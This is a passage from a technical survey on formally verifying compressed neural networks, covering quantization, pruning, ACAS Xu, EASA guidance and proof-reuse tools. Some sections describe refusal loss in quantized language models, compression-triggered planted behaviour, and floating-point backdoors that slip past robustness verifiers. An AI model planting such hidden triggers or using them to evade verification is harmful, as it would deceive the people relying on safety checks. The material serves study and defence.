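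These regularities are not guaranteed to hold. Total variation also gives a proven upper limit on the share of changed tokens, but that limit is several times the share Felicio observed. On computer code, the ratio fell below one for two of three newly tested models.

### Refusals after compression

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether stable text quality is evidence that a language model compressed by quantization still refuses harmful requests. The study covers 45 quantized copies of six models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. In nine of the copies, a standard measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose quality score rose by 8 points. At least 68% of the harmful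 requests must have received a different kind of response from this copy than from the baseline.

Seven of the nine cases came from 11 copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Copies in another format at 5 bits or more changed by less than 3 points on a related measure of refusal. Internal similarity was also a poor warning sign. Kadadekar compared the direction in each network's activations that separates refusing from complying. That direction stayed almost parallel to the original's (cosine similarity above 0.97) in every quantized copy examined, including those whose refusals had collapsed. The requests were single-turn and in English, and other language models graded the responses, so the exact rates may not hold in other settings.

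Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, attacked 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques and concluded that further training and distillation may systematically weaken safety behaviour. Released models differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of distillation. Someone with access to a model's training can also plant behaviour that appears only after compression.

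### Robustness does not rise steadily with precision

All of these studies compare answers on a fixed list of inputs. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) instead checked every allowed small perturbation of each test image, so their results cover the worst case among those perturbations. They asked whether a verification result for a network at one precision still holds at another.

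Rounding alone can change whether a condition holds, and more precision does not always help. With one, two and three fractional bits (binary digits after the point), the value 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, if ties go up. The condition "at least 0.3" holds for the exact value and with one or three bits, but fails with two. Giacobbe and colleagues build a network with four hidden neurons whose robustness changes in the same way. Around one input, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust, but the version with two is not. Around another input, only the version with two is robust.

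They then trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. To verify the quantized versions, they translated the chip's integer arithmetic, including rounding, into a logical formula and gave it to a constraint solver. The median check took 3 hours 41 minutes. They used Reluplex for the unquantized network. They reached a definite answer at every precision for 244 images, each with changes of one or two units per pixel, presumably on the usual 256-level scale.

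| Precision | Accuracy | Robust images | Robust before quantization, attackable after | Attackable before quantization, robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Unquantized | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

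Most of the 25% at 6 bits presumably reflects the drop in accuracy. In the 10-bit row, the number of robust images is the same as before quantization, but one image has lost its robustness and another has gained it. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, so a proof of robustness at one precision doesn't guarantee robustness at a higher or lower one. A fifth of the attacks that Reluplex found on the unquantized network failed on the 10-bit version.

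The average and worst-case results differed more clearly in a second experiment. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100 and computed the largest possible gap between predictions for two students who differ only in gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision and was slightly lower at 6 bits than at 10.

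### ACAS Xu: the benchmark networks are compressed tables

The ACAS Xu networks, which verification papers usually treat as the originals, are themselves lossy compressions of a lookup table. The table contains a score for each possible advisory in each discretized encounter between two aircraft, and the aircraft follows the best-scoring advisory. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for current avionics, so the developers trained networks to approximate it. They found in simulation that the networks performed as well as the table and concluded that the networks could replace it.

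According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), ACAS-Xu uses five lookup tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million encounters and takes 944 megabytes. The nine networks that replace one table take about half a megabyte.

A table has finitely many entries, so Boniol and colleagues could compare five of the 45 networks with it entry by entry. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of the entries that advise no turn, but on only 57% to 70% of those that advise a turn. No-turn encounters make up a large part of the table, so an average over all entries hides the lower agreement on turns. A weak turn in place of a strong one counts as a mismatch, just like a turn in the wrong direction. Each network also replaces only one slice of its table, so the figures overstate the mismatch if the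 comparison covered the whole table.

The tables and the networks also differ in the properties they satisfy. Boniol and colleagues converted each table's advisories into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that reproduces every advisory exactly in under 3 megabytes. They used these diagrams to check ten properties that the developers of Reluplex had proposed for the networks. Four fail on at least one table, and Boniol and colleagues report that several properties verified on networks do not hold on the tables. Part of this difference may arise because the Reluplex proofs covered only some of the 45 networks.

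Another remedy is to keep the network and store the correct table entry for every grid point where it errs, so that the system checks those entries before running the network (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). In simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system, their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and a small store covered the rest. This guarantees that the system matches the table at the grid points, but not at the states between them.

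### Bak and Tran's closed-loop check

Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern a single advisory, for example that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the next network's input. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

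The assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left.

The method has four steps:

1. Round the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and one can simply run it on each of them. (This rounds the inputs and leaves the weights alone.)
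2. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
3. Work backwards from each cell. Compute exactly which states could have led there one second earlier, and keep those in which the network would have given the required advisory. Repeat until no states remain or the path reaches a valid starting position.
4. If a path reaches a starting position, replay that encounter on the networks without rounding. If it turns out to be harmless, make the grid finer and try again.

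Bak and Tran had hoped to prove the system safe, but their search usually found an unsafe path in under a minute, and replays with the unrounded networks confirmed near-collisions. In one encounter, a fast intruder comes up behind a slower aircraft that is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory changes suddenly a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π.

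The method proved safety in about 32 minutes when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof covers only the system with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran note that the unrounded system could still be unsafe. In the range between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a real failure at 964.

Bak and Tran also compared the search with random testing. The developers had evaluated the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters, so they ran batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe encounters on average, or about one in 88,000. With a changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so most batches would have contained none. In 150 million runs with a changing vertical separation, no failure involved an aircraft flying faster than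 343 feet per second. The failure at 964 feet per second also involved a changing vertical separation.

The result shows a definite fault in the published networks. The favourable assumptions make it more serious, because the failures occur without sensor error, a slow pilot or a manoeuvring intruder. The result doesn't establish that compression caused the fault. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters on the tables, and they suggest that one of the failures might go away if the system began to act at a greater distance, which would be a design change. The result also doesn't show that the certified system is unsafe. The networks compress an early prototype, as the paper's title says, and Boniol and colleagues describe the operational logic as certified lookup tables. Assessing that system would require running the closed-loop analysis on those tables, or on whatever compressed version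 an aircraft carries.

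## Deploying the small network: verify after the last change

A team can prune or distil a network, verify the compressed network and deploy exactly that network. The original only supplies starting weights or training targets. Because it never runs, its differences from the compressed network don't matter, and the team doesn't need a theorem linking the two. The team does have to make sure that nothing changes between verification and deployment, including details that engineers easily overlook, such as the order in which a chip adds numbers.

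### The order of steps

For a pruned network, a workable order is:

1. Train the original.
2. Prune it.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights.
4. Merge or convert layers into the form that the product will run.
5. Quantize, if the product needs it.
6. Compile for the target hardware and fix the versions of the software libraries.
7. Verify the compiled network, or a model that reproduces its arithmetic.
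8. Deploy that exact build.

For a distilled network, training the student replaces steps 2 and 3.

Some mistakes in the order of the steps only reduce accuracy or waste time. Fine-tuning before pruning can't repair the damage pruning does. Fine-tuning in full precision after quantization moves the weights off the coarse grid, so the team has to quantize again.

Verifying too early is more dangerous because nothing visibly goes wrong. The pruned three-neuron network g = h₁ − 0.5h₂ never exceeds 2, which is below its limit of 2.5. Suppose a team proves this and then fine-tunes the network, raising the weight of h₁ from 1 to 1.3. The output at (1, 1) is now 2.6, which exceeds the limit. The proof is still correct for the network before fine-tuning, but that network is no longer the one in the product. The property would have held for any increase up to a weight of 1.25, but the team would have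 to prove that too.

If a query fails, the team has to return to an earlier step. It might add the counterexample to the training data and retrain, but then it has to prove every property again, including those that held before. Each round requires a full verification run unless the team can reuse parts of an earlier proof.

Verification is more forgiving than testing in one respect. If a team tries 20 pruned networks on one test set and keeps the best, the winning score is probably too optimistic. If it tries 20 with a sound verifier and keeps one that passes, the proof is as good as if that network had been the only candidate. (With a buggy verifier, though, this kind of selection favours networks that trigger the bugs.)

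### Pruning for verification in 2020

Guidotti and colleagues tested this approach on fully connected classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. One architecture had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and the other had twice as many in each layer. They pruned and fine-tuned the networks before giving them to three verifiers: Marabou, MIPVerify (which translates the network into an optimization problem) and ERAN in its complete mode.

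Each hidden layer included batch normalization, which rescales every neuron's weighted sum z to

γ(z − μ)/√(σ + ε₀) + β.

Here μ and σ are the estimated mean and variance of z, ε₀ is a small constant, and γ and β are learned during training. A neuron with a γ close to zero passes on almost no information about its input. Neuron pruning therefore added a penalty on the size of the γ values to the training loss, then deleted the neurons with the smallest γ values. Weight pruning removed the smallest weights.

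Some verifiers don't accept batch normalization, so Guidotti and colleagues merged it into the preceding layer after fine-tuning. A neuron's weights w become sw, and its bias b becomes s(b − μ) + β, where s = γ/√(σ + ε₀). Over the real numbers, the merged layer computes the same function as the original two.

The verifier had up to 600 seconds per query to determine whether changing each pixel by less than 0.1 could alter the classification. These are the results for the smaller architecture on MNIST. The robustness column comes from a simple gradient attack, which does not prove that a network is robust.

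| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Robustness to attack | Marabou, of 19 | MIPVerify, of 20 | ERAN, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 0.982 | 0.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of neurons removed | 83 | 40,482 | 0.982 | 0.264 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Half removed | 55 | 27,804 | 0.975 | 0.204 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Three quarters removed | 27 | 9,624 | 0.951 | 0.170 | 18 | 16* | 20 |
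| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 0.982 | 0.346 | 8 | 5* | 14 |

None of the tools solved any query about the unpruned network, but they solved nearly all of them once it was pruned to 27 neurons. That pruning raised the error rate from 1.8% to 4.9% and reduced robustness to attack by almost half. Removing half of the neurons reduced accuracy much less, and ERAN still solved 17 queries.

A query counts as "solved" if the search finished, whether it proved robustness or found an attack. The test images included some that the gradient attack had already broken, so 20 solved queries do not necessarily mean 20 proofs of robustness.

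On the larger architecture, pruning from 224 neurons to 44 had a similar effect, with 18, 14 and 19 queries solved. Pruning to 111 neurons barely helped, with 0, 0 and 1 solved. The 111-neuron network was about as hard to verify as the unpruned 112-neuron one, which suggests that the number of neurons left matters more than the share removed.

The asterisks mark numerical failures, which Guidotti and colleagues counted as timeouts. MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" instead of an answer. Its developers confirmed that the sparse matrices left by pruning caused problems for its underlying solver, Gurobi. On other heavily pruned or penalized networks, Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed. Some of its queries were about images with a known attack, for which that answer would have been a false proof. Replaying known attacks is a quick way to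 catch this kind of error.

Verifiers have improved so much since 2020 that the solved counts are now mostly of historical interest. But a team whose network is too hard for today's tools to verify still has to choose between accuracy and a network it can verify.

### Why removing neurons helps more than removing weights

MIPVerify encodes each unstable ReLU neuron with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. If the weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y = max(0, z) satisfies

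y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver may have to try both values for every such neuron.

Deleting a neuron removes its y, its a and all four of its constraints. Going from 112 neurons to 27 cuts the maximum number of combinations from 2^112 (about 5 × 10³³) to 2^27 (about 134 million). Deleting 90% of the weights shortens the formulas for z but can leave all 112 choices in place. Deleting weights probably helps indirectly, because a sum with fewer terms tends to have a narrower range, which makes more neurons stable.

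Another network in the study supports this explanation. Guidotti and colleagues trained it with the strongest penalty on the γ values but kept all 112 neurons and 52,896 weights. ERAN still solved all 20 queries, and MIPVerify solved 15. In Gurobi's logs, such networks and neuron-pruned ones had fewer than a quarter as many integer variables as weight-pruned ones. The penalty had effectively switched off many neurons, and the verifiers dropped them automatically. This network was also slightly more accurate than the 27-neuron version (0.961 against 0.951), so the deletion step may not be worth doing if verification is the only aim.

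Incomplete verifiers don't split cases, and their running time depends more on the amount of arithmetic. ERAN's incomplete mode took 2.12 seconds per MNIST query on the unpruned network, 0.40 seconds on the 27-neuron network and 0.23 seconds on the network with 90% of its weights removed, which had the fewest weights of the three.

### How much to prune

A smaller network is not necessarily more robust, even at the same accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, varied the share of weights removed and counted how many robustness properties α,β-CROWN could prove. They used a small residual network on MNIST and on images of Mars with and without frost. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and pruned each at eight levels, from 10% to 80% of the convolutional weights. They then retrained each pruned network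 until it reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. The verifier had five minutes for each of 100 inputs per network.

The table shows the average number of properties proved out of 100, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.006 | MNIST, ε = 0.008 | Mars, ε = 0.0003 | Mars, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
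| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning level is 40% to 50% for MNIST and 70% to 80% for the Mars images. The evidence for an exact optimum is weak. The gain at 40% on MNIST is about three properties, while networks with the same level of pruning typically differ by 13 or more. On the Mars images, the unpruned networks did best or tied for best at the two largest values of ε. The abstract recommends 70% to 90% for these images, but the experiments stopped at 80%.

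The drop on MNIST is much clearer. With 80% of the weights removed, the verifier proved about 30 fewer properties at ε = 0.006, while accuracy stayed above 99.4%. A team that chose its pruning level by accuracy alone would have missed this drop. It should run the verifier at several pruning levels and on several seeds, since the seed can affect the results more than moderate pruning does.

The perturbations were also very small. If the Mars images use a scale from 0 to 1 with 256 grey levels, one level is about 0.004, and even the largest ε used for them is less than a quarter of a level. No other 8-bit image would then lie within the verified range.

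### Distilling into a form that is easier to check

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained neural controller into a decision tree. The tree reaches an action through a series of threshold tests on its inputs, so each leaf covers a box of inputs and assigns them all the same action. A solver can handle such a tree much more easily than a network.

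VIPER builds the tree in rounds:

1. Run a controller and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would choose.
3. Give each state a weight V(s) − min_a Q(s, a). Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward after action a in state s, and V(s) is the estimate for the best action.
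4. Fit a new tree to all the states collected so far, sampled according to their weights.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to states the network would have avoided, and the tree needs to learn what to do there. Because the tree's size is limited, the weights prioritize states where a wrong action does more harm.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree for a toy version of Pong never loses and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. They also proved robustness properties of a tree for a version of Atari Pong. Each tree performed as well as the network. The guarantees cover the trees, and the first two also depend on the equations used to model the game or the cart. The Pong trees take positions and velocities as input instead of pixels, so a product with a camera would need a vision component that these proofs don't cover. A tree for a harder task may have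 to be much larger or may perform worse.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose going further by replacing learned behaviour with ordinary code. A neural network would first learn to do a task. Automated tools would then extract what it had learned as a program, and an AI system would search for a proof that the program meets a formal specification. People wouldn't have to trust the network or the system that found the proof, because a small, simple program can check the proof. The guarantee would apply to the code, and only to the behaviour that the specification describes.

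*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that performs a version of the extraction step. It starts with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. MIPS tries to write that state as integers, tabulates how each input changes them, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. The result is a Python program. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, compared with 30 for GPT-4, which wrote programs without a trained network. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, but it left no correct program to deploy for the 30 tasks it failed. Even when extraction succeeds, it does not prove the program correct, so someone still has to verify it.

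Progress on the proof step has been faster. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write code with a machine-checked proof from a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. None of these tasks involved extracting anything from a trained network. A specification is easy to write for sorting a list or adding numbers, but nobody has a complete formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph, and tasks of that kind are often the reason for using a neural network. This route therefore looks most promising for controllers and algorithms, and for partial specifications such as "never accelerate when the measured distance is below 5 metres".

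### The arithmetic that the product actually runs

Giacobbe and colleagues showed that quantizing a network can remove its robustness, even at 10 bits. Compilation can also change a network's outputs without altering any stored weights.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A neuron adds up hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the software library, the chip and the number of inputs processed together.

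Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this rounding into false robustness proofs. They ran MIPVerify on networks trained to be robust, then tested each network with five standard implementations of its convolutional layers. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports that the network is robust around it.
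2. Find the allowed perturbation that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make tiny random changes, of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, until the running network gives a wrong answer.

A counterexample to a supposedly proved property was found in 82 of 320 cases, and all five implementations failed at least once. The one based on the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but rounds less accurately, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

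These images were deliberately borderline, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds happened to leave a safety margin.

That margin disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN proved robust but that gave wrong answers in all five implementations. Verifiers often merge a layer of always-active neurons with the next layer, so they use (W₂W₁)x while the deployed network computes W₂(W₁x). The two expressions are equal over the real numbers, but rounding can make their results differ. Merging batch normalization before verification creates the same mismatch if the deployed network runs the unmerged layers, so merging belongs in step 4.

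*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how large the gap between the verified network and the deployed program can become. Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors, so their bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, but those bounds may still miss outputs that the deployed program can produce.

To demonstrate this, they added a hidden "detector" neuron to an MNIST classifier. One version adds 512 ones, then adds ω = 2⁵³, and then subtracts ω. Adding in that order gives 512. If ω comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The detector can then activate a backdoor that changes the classifier's output. Another version uses ω + 1 − ω to distinguish 32-bit from 64-bit arithmetic.

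Accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. In one network, the backdoor was on when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and off when it handled them in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed both the precision-triggered backdoor and the hardest order-triggered one. That order-triggered backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but it could activate in others.

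An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain anything like this, and ordinary rounding differences matter mainly when a property holds by a tiny margin. The attack matters more to anyone who downloads a compressed network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to judge its safety. Jia and Rinard also warn that an informal allowance, such as verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and then claiming only ε = 0.09999, gives no guarantee.

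The first of two better remedies is to make the computation deterministic and have the verifier copy it. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed sum if they are computed with the same precision, rounding and order of additions. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard in general.

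The second remedy is quantized arithmetic. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀, every weight a multiple of s₁, and every bias a multiple of s₀s₁. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is always below E, and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so rounding removes any error below 1/512. Pure integer arithmetic has the same advantage, because the order of addition doesn't affect integer sums unless they overflow. Quantization can thus make the final guarantee easier to obtain, if it comes before verification and the verifier models the rounding.

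### What EASA asks for after training

EASA addresses these late changes in its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, is still the latest final version. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and took comments on it until 12 August, according to its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a separate notice, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act.

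Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. Its objectives show what a company seeking approval should expect. These are the main ones for a compressed network:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimization after training that may affect behaviour, such as pruning or quantization, and assess its impact |
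| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimization made after training, with the tools used, and validate its impact |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess how differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the final model could affect its behaviour |
| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Check performance, stability and robustness again on the executable model |

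According to EASA, an optimization that changes a model's behaviour or performance has to go back to the learning stage, so that the verification of the trained model covers it. Implementation can include only optimizations that leave both unaffected, within tolerances set in advance. A team that prunes a network after verifying it therefore can't assume that the pruning counts as implementation.

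EASA's examples of acceptable implementation changes include fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd algorithms for convolution, even though either can make a network lose robustness that had been proved. EASA requires the applicant to confirm that no impact on behaviour is foreseen, but agreement within a tolerance on test inputs would not establish this for a borderline robustness property. For IMP-06, EASA expects specific methods, such as formal methods, to be necessary.

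IMP-07 doesn't apply if the applicant verifies all of the model's properties on the target platform, which amounts to verifying after the last change. This is hardest on graphics processors. EASA notes that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover features such as non-deterministic pipelining, and that these processors will need their own guidance.

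## Reusing the original's proof to verify the compressed network faster

A team that verified the original network f before compressing it still has to verify the compressed network g, but it can reuse pieces of the proof about f by checking each one against g's own weights. Each piece that passes saves time. If a piece fails, the verifier searches as usual, and only the time spent on the check is lost. The resulting proof about g does not rely on g behaving like f.

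Reuse requires that the verifier made useful progress on f, so a failed attempt, such as Neurify's on the original DAVE-2, would probably leave little to reuse. The methods below also require each neuron of g to have a counterpart in f, which generally rules out distilled students.

### Proof templates

A template is a set of values for the neurons in some intermediate layer k, stored as a box with one interval per neuron. It is valid for a network if the verifier can prove that every point in the box leads to an acceptable output after the remaining layers. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates for checking one network against many perturbations. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, extended them to compressed versions of a network with a tool named FANC, which works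 in four steps:

1. Make templates on f. Divide the image into patches and, for each patch, look for a large ε at which the verifier can still prove f robust when only that patch changes. Pass this set of images through the first k layers and store a box around the result.
2. Adapt the templates to g. Run the unperturbed image through g's first k layers and stretch each box to include a small region around the resulting point.
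3. Verify the templates on g. Pass each stretched box through g's remaining layers, and discard it if the verifier can't prove the property.
4. Answer the queries. Pass each query's input set through g's first k layers. If the result lies inside a surviving template, the property holds and the analysis can stop there. Otherwise, continue to the output.

Skipping step 3 could produce false proofs. Suppose the last layer of f computes 1.24a − b, the output must be positive, and a template allows a in [2, 4] and b in [0, 2.45]. The smallest output is 1.24 × 2 − 2.45 = 0.03, so the template is valid for f. If quantization rounds the weight 1.24 to 1.2 in g, the smallest output becomes −0.05. A query on g that reaches a = 2 and b = 2.45 would lie inside the template and still violate the property.

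On the quantized networks that Ugare and colleagues tested, 15–25% of the adapted templates failed this check for MNIST and 46–72% failed for CIFAR-10. A failure doesn't show that g violates the property, since loose bounds or too much stretching can also make a template fail.

FANC saves time when many queries share a few templates. For example, proving that no change to a 2 × 2 patch can alter an MNIST classification takes 729 queries per image. Proving ordinary robustness, where every pixel can change slightly, takes only one query per image, and making templates for it takes more time than they save.

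*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* also reuses stored sets of neuron values and gives conditions under which a verifier needs to analyse only a small part of a changed network.

### The branching tree

A complete verifier makes case splits on unstable neurons. These splits form a tree whose leaves are the subproblems the verifier could solve without splitting further.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save this tree from the proof about f. Their tool, IVAN, starts verifying g at the leaves and computes new bounds for each one using g's weights. It splits a leaf further only if these bounds don't prove the property there. Each split includes both possible signs of the neuron's sum, so the leaves cover every input in P for g too, and IVAN therefore remains sound and complete.

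In the paper's small example, the verifier computes bounds nine times for f, once for the whole problem and twice for each of four splits. The finished tree has five leaves, so if the verifier starts from them, it computes bounds only five times for g. In general, a tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so reusing the leaves can avoid almost half the computations.

IVAN saves more time by removing splits that helped little on f. It measures how much each split improved the lower bound in its two subproblems. If the smaller improvement is below a threshold, IVAN removes the split and keeps only one of the two subtrees, which covers both cases without the condition on the removed neuron. In the example, the resulting tree has three leaves, and all three pass on g. For any new splits, IVAN also favours neurons that worked well on f.

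If compression changes only the last layer, one can sometimes know in advance that every leaf will pass. Let the property be cᵀy ≥ 0 for output y, and suppose the old tree proves cᵀy ≥ M for some M > 0. The same tree proves the property for g if the matrix E of weight changes satisfies

‖E‖ ≤ M / (‖c‖ η),

where η is the largest length of any vector that, according to the verifier's bounds, can enter the last layer. The new weights move y by at most ‖E‖η, so they lower cᵀy by at most ‖c‖‖E‖η, which is no more than M. Quantization usually changes every layer, so this result rarely applies to it directly.

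According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), a successor to IVAN chooses which nodes of the old tree to visit based on their potential for counterexamples. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea by reusing leaves across successive queries about a single network.

### Unsatisfiable cores

A saved tree is less useful after neuron pruning, because some of its splits may concern neurons that no longer exist. Li and Li therefore save smaller pieces of the proof. Their tool, MUC-G4, uses a solver that tries combinations of neuron states, on or off, and looks for one that permits a violation. When a combination permits no violation, MUC-G4 drops states from it until every remaining state is needed to rule out a violation. The remaining states form a minimal unsatisfiable core.

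In the three-neuron network f = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 5h₃, the single state "h₃ off" is a core. If h₃ is off, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.8, so f is at most 1.8 and can't exceed the limit of 2.5. This core rules out four of the eight on/off combinations. Suppose compression keeps all three neurons but raises the weight of h₁ from 1 to 1.3. With h₃ off, the output can then reach 1.3 × 1.8 = 2.34, so the core still holds. At a weight of 1.4, it can reach 2.52, and the core fails.

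To verify g, MUC-G4 checks each old core against g's own equations. It replaces unstable neurons outside the core with linear bounds that contain their true behaviour, so anything impossible under the bounds is also impossible in g. If a core still holds, the solver skips every combination that contains it; otherwise, it searches those combinations. If f had a counterexample, MUC-G4 first looks for one in g with the same neuron states.

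### Measured speedups

| Tool | Baseline | Networks | Compression | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANC | DeepZ, an incomplete verifier | Four MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, 1,400 to 8,960 neurons | Quantization | Median 1.55, maximum 4.1 |
| FANC | DeepZ | The same four | 10% to 90% of weights pruned | Median 1.48, maximum 2.8 |
| IVAN | Branch and bound with linear programming | Five MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, 512 to 9,508 neurons | Quantization | Geometric mean 2.4, maximum 43 |
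| IVAN | RefineZono, a complete verifier | ACAS Xu | Quantization | Geometric mean 3.8 |
| MUC-G4 | Its own solver without reuse | ACAS Xu | Quantization | Average 14.1 |
| MUC-G4 | Its own solver without reuse | Eight MNIST classifiers, 20 to 200 hidden neurons | 20% of connections pruned | Average 9.2 |

These figures don't rank the tools, because the baselines differ so much. MUC-G4 has the largest averages, but its baseline is slow. Li and Li built a plain solver on an ordinary linear-programming package so that the search strategies of existing verifiers would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that overall performance "may not be satisfactory" as a result. The best current tools already settle the ACAS Xu queries quickly from scratch, so a 14-fold gain over a plain solver doesn't show that reuse would beat them. None of the three studies measures how much reuse would speed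 up a current GPU-based verifier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) brings a related idea closer to such tools by storing conflicts from one branch-and-bound run and using them in later ones.

FANC's figures leave out the time needed to make the templates. When Ugare and colleagues included it and verified f plus one quantized version, the speedup ranged from 0.99 to 2.35. Additional compressed versions can reuse the same templates, which spreads that time over more verifications. Their quantized networks convert the weights back to floating point before computing, so the proofs don't cover a product that uses integer arithmetic.

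IVAN helps mainly with hard queries. In the case with a 43-fold speedup, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because the baseline's tree had 345 nodes, while IVAN needed 14 bound computations. Most queries about the same network were easy, and IVAN barely sped them up.

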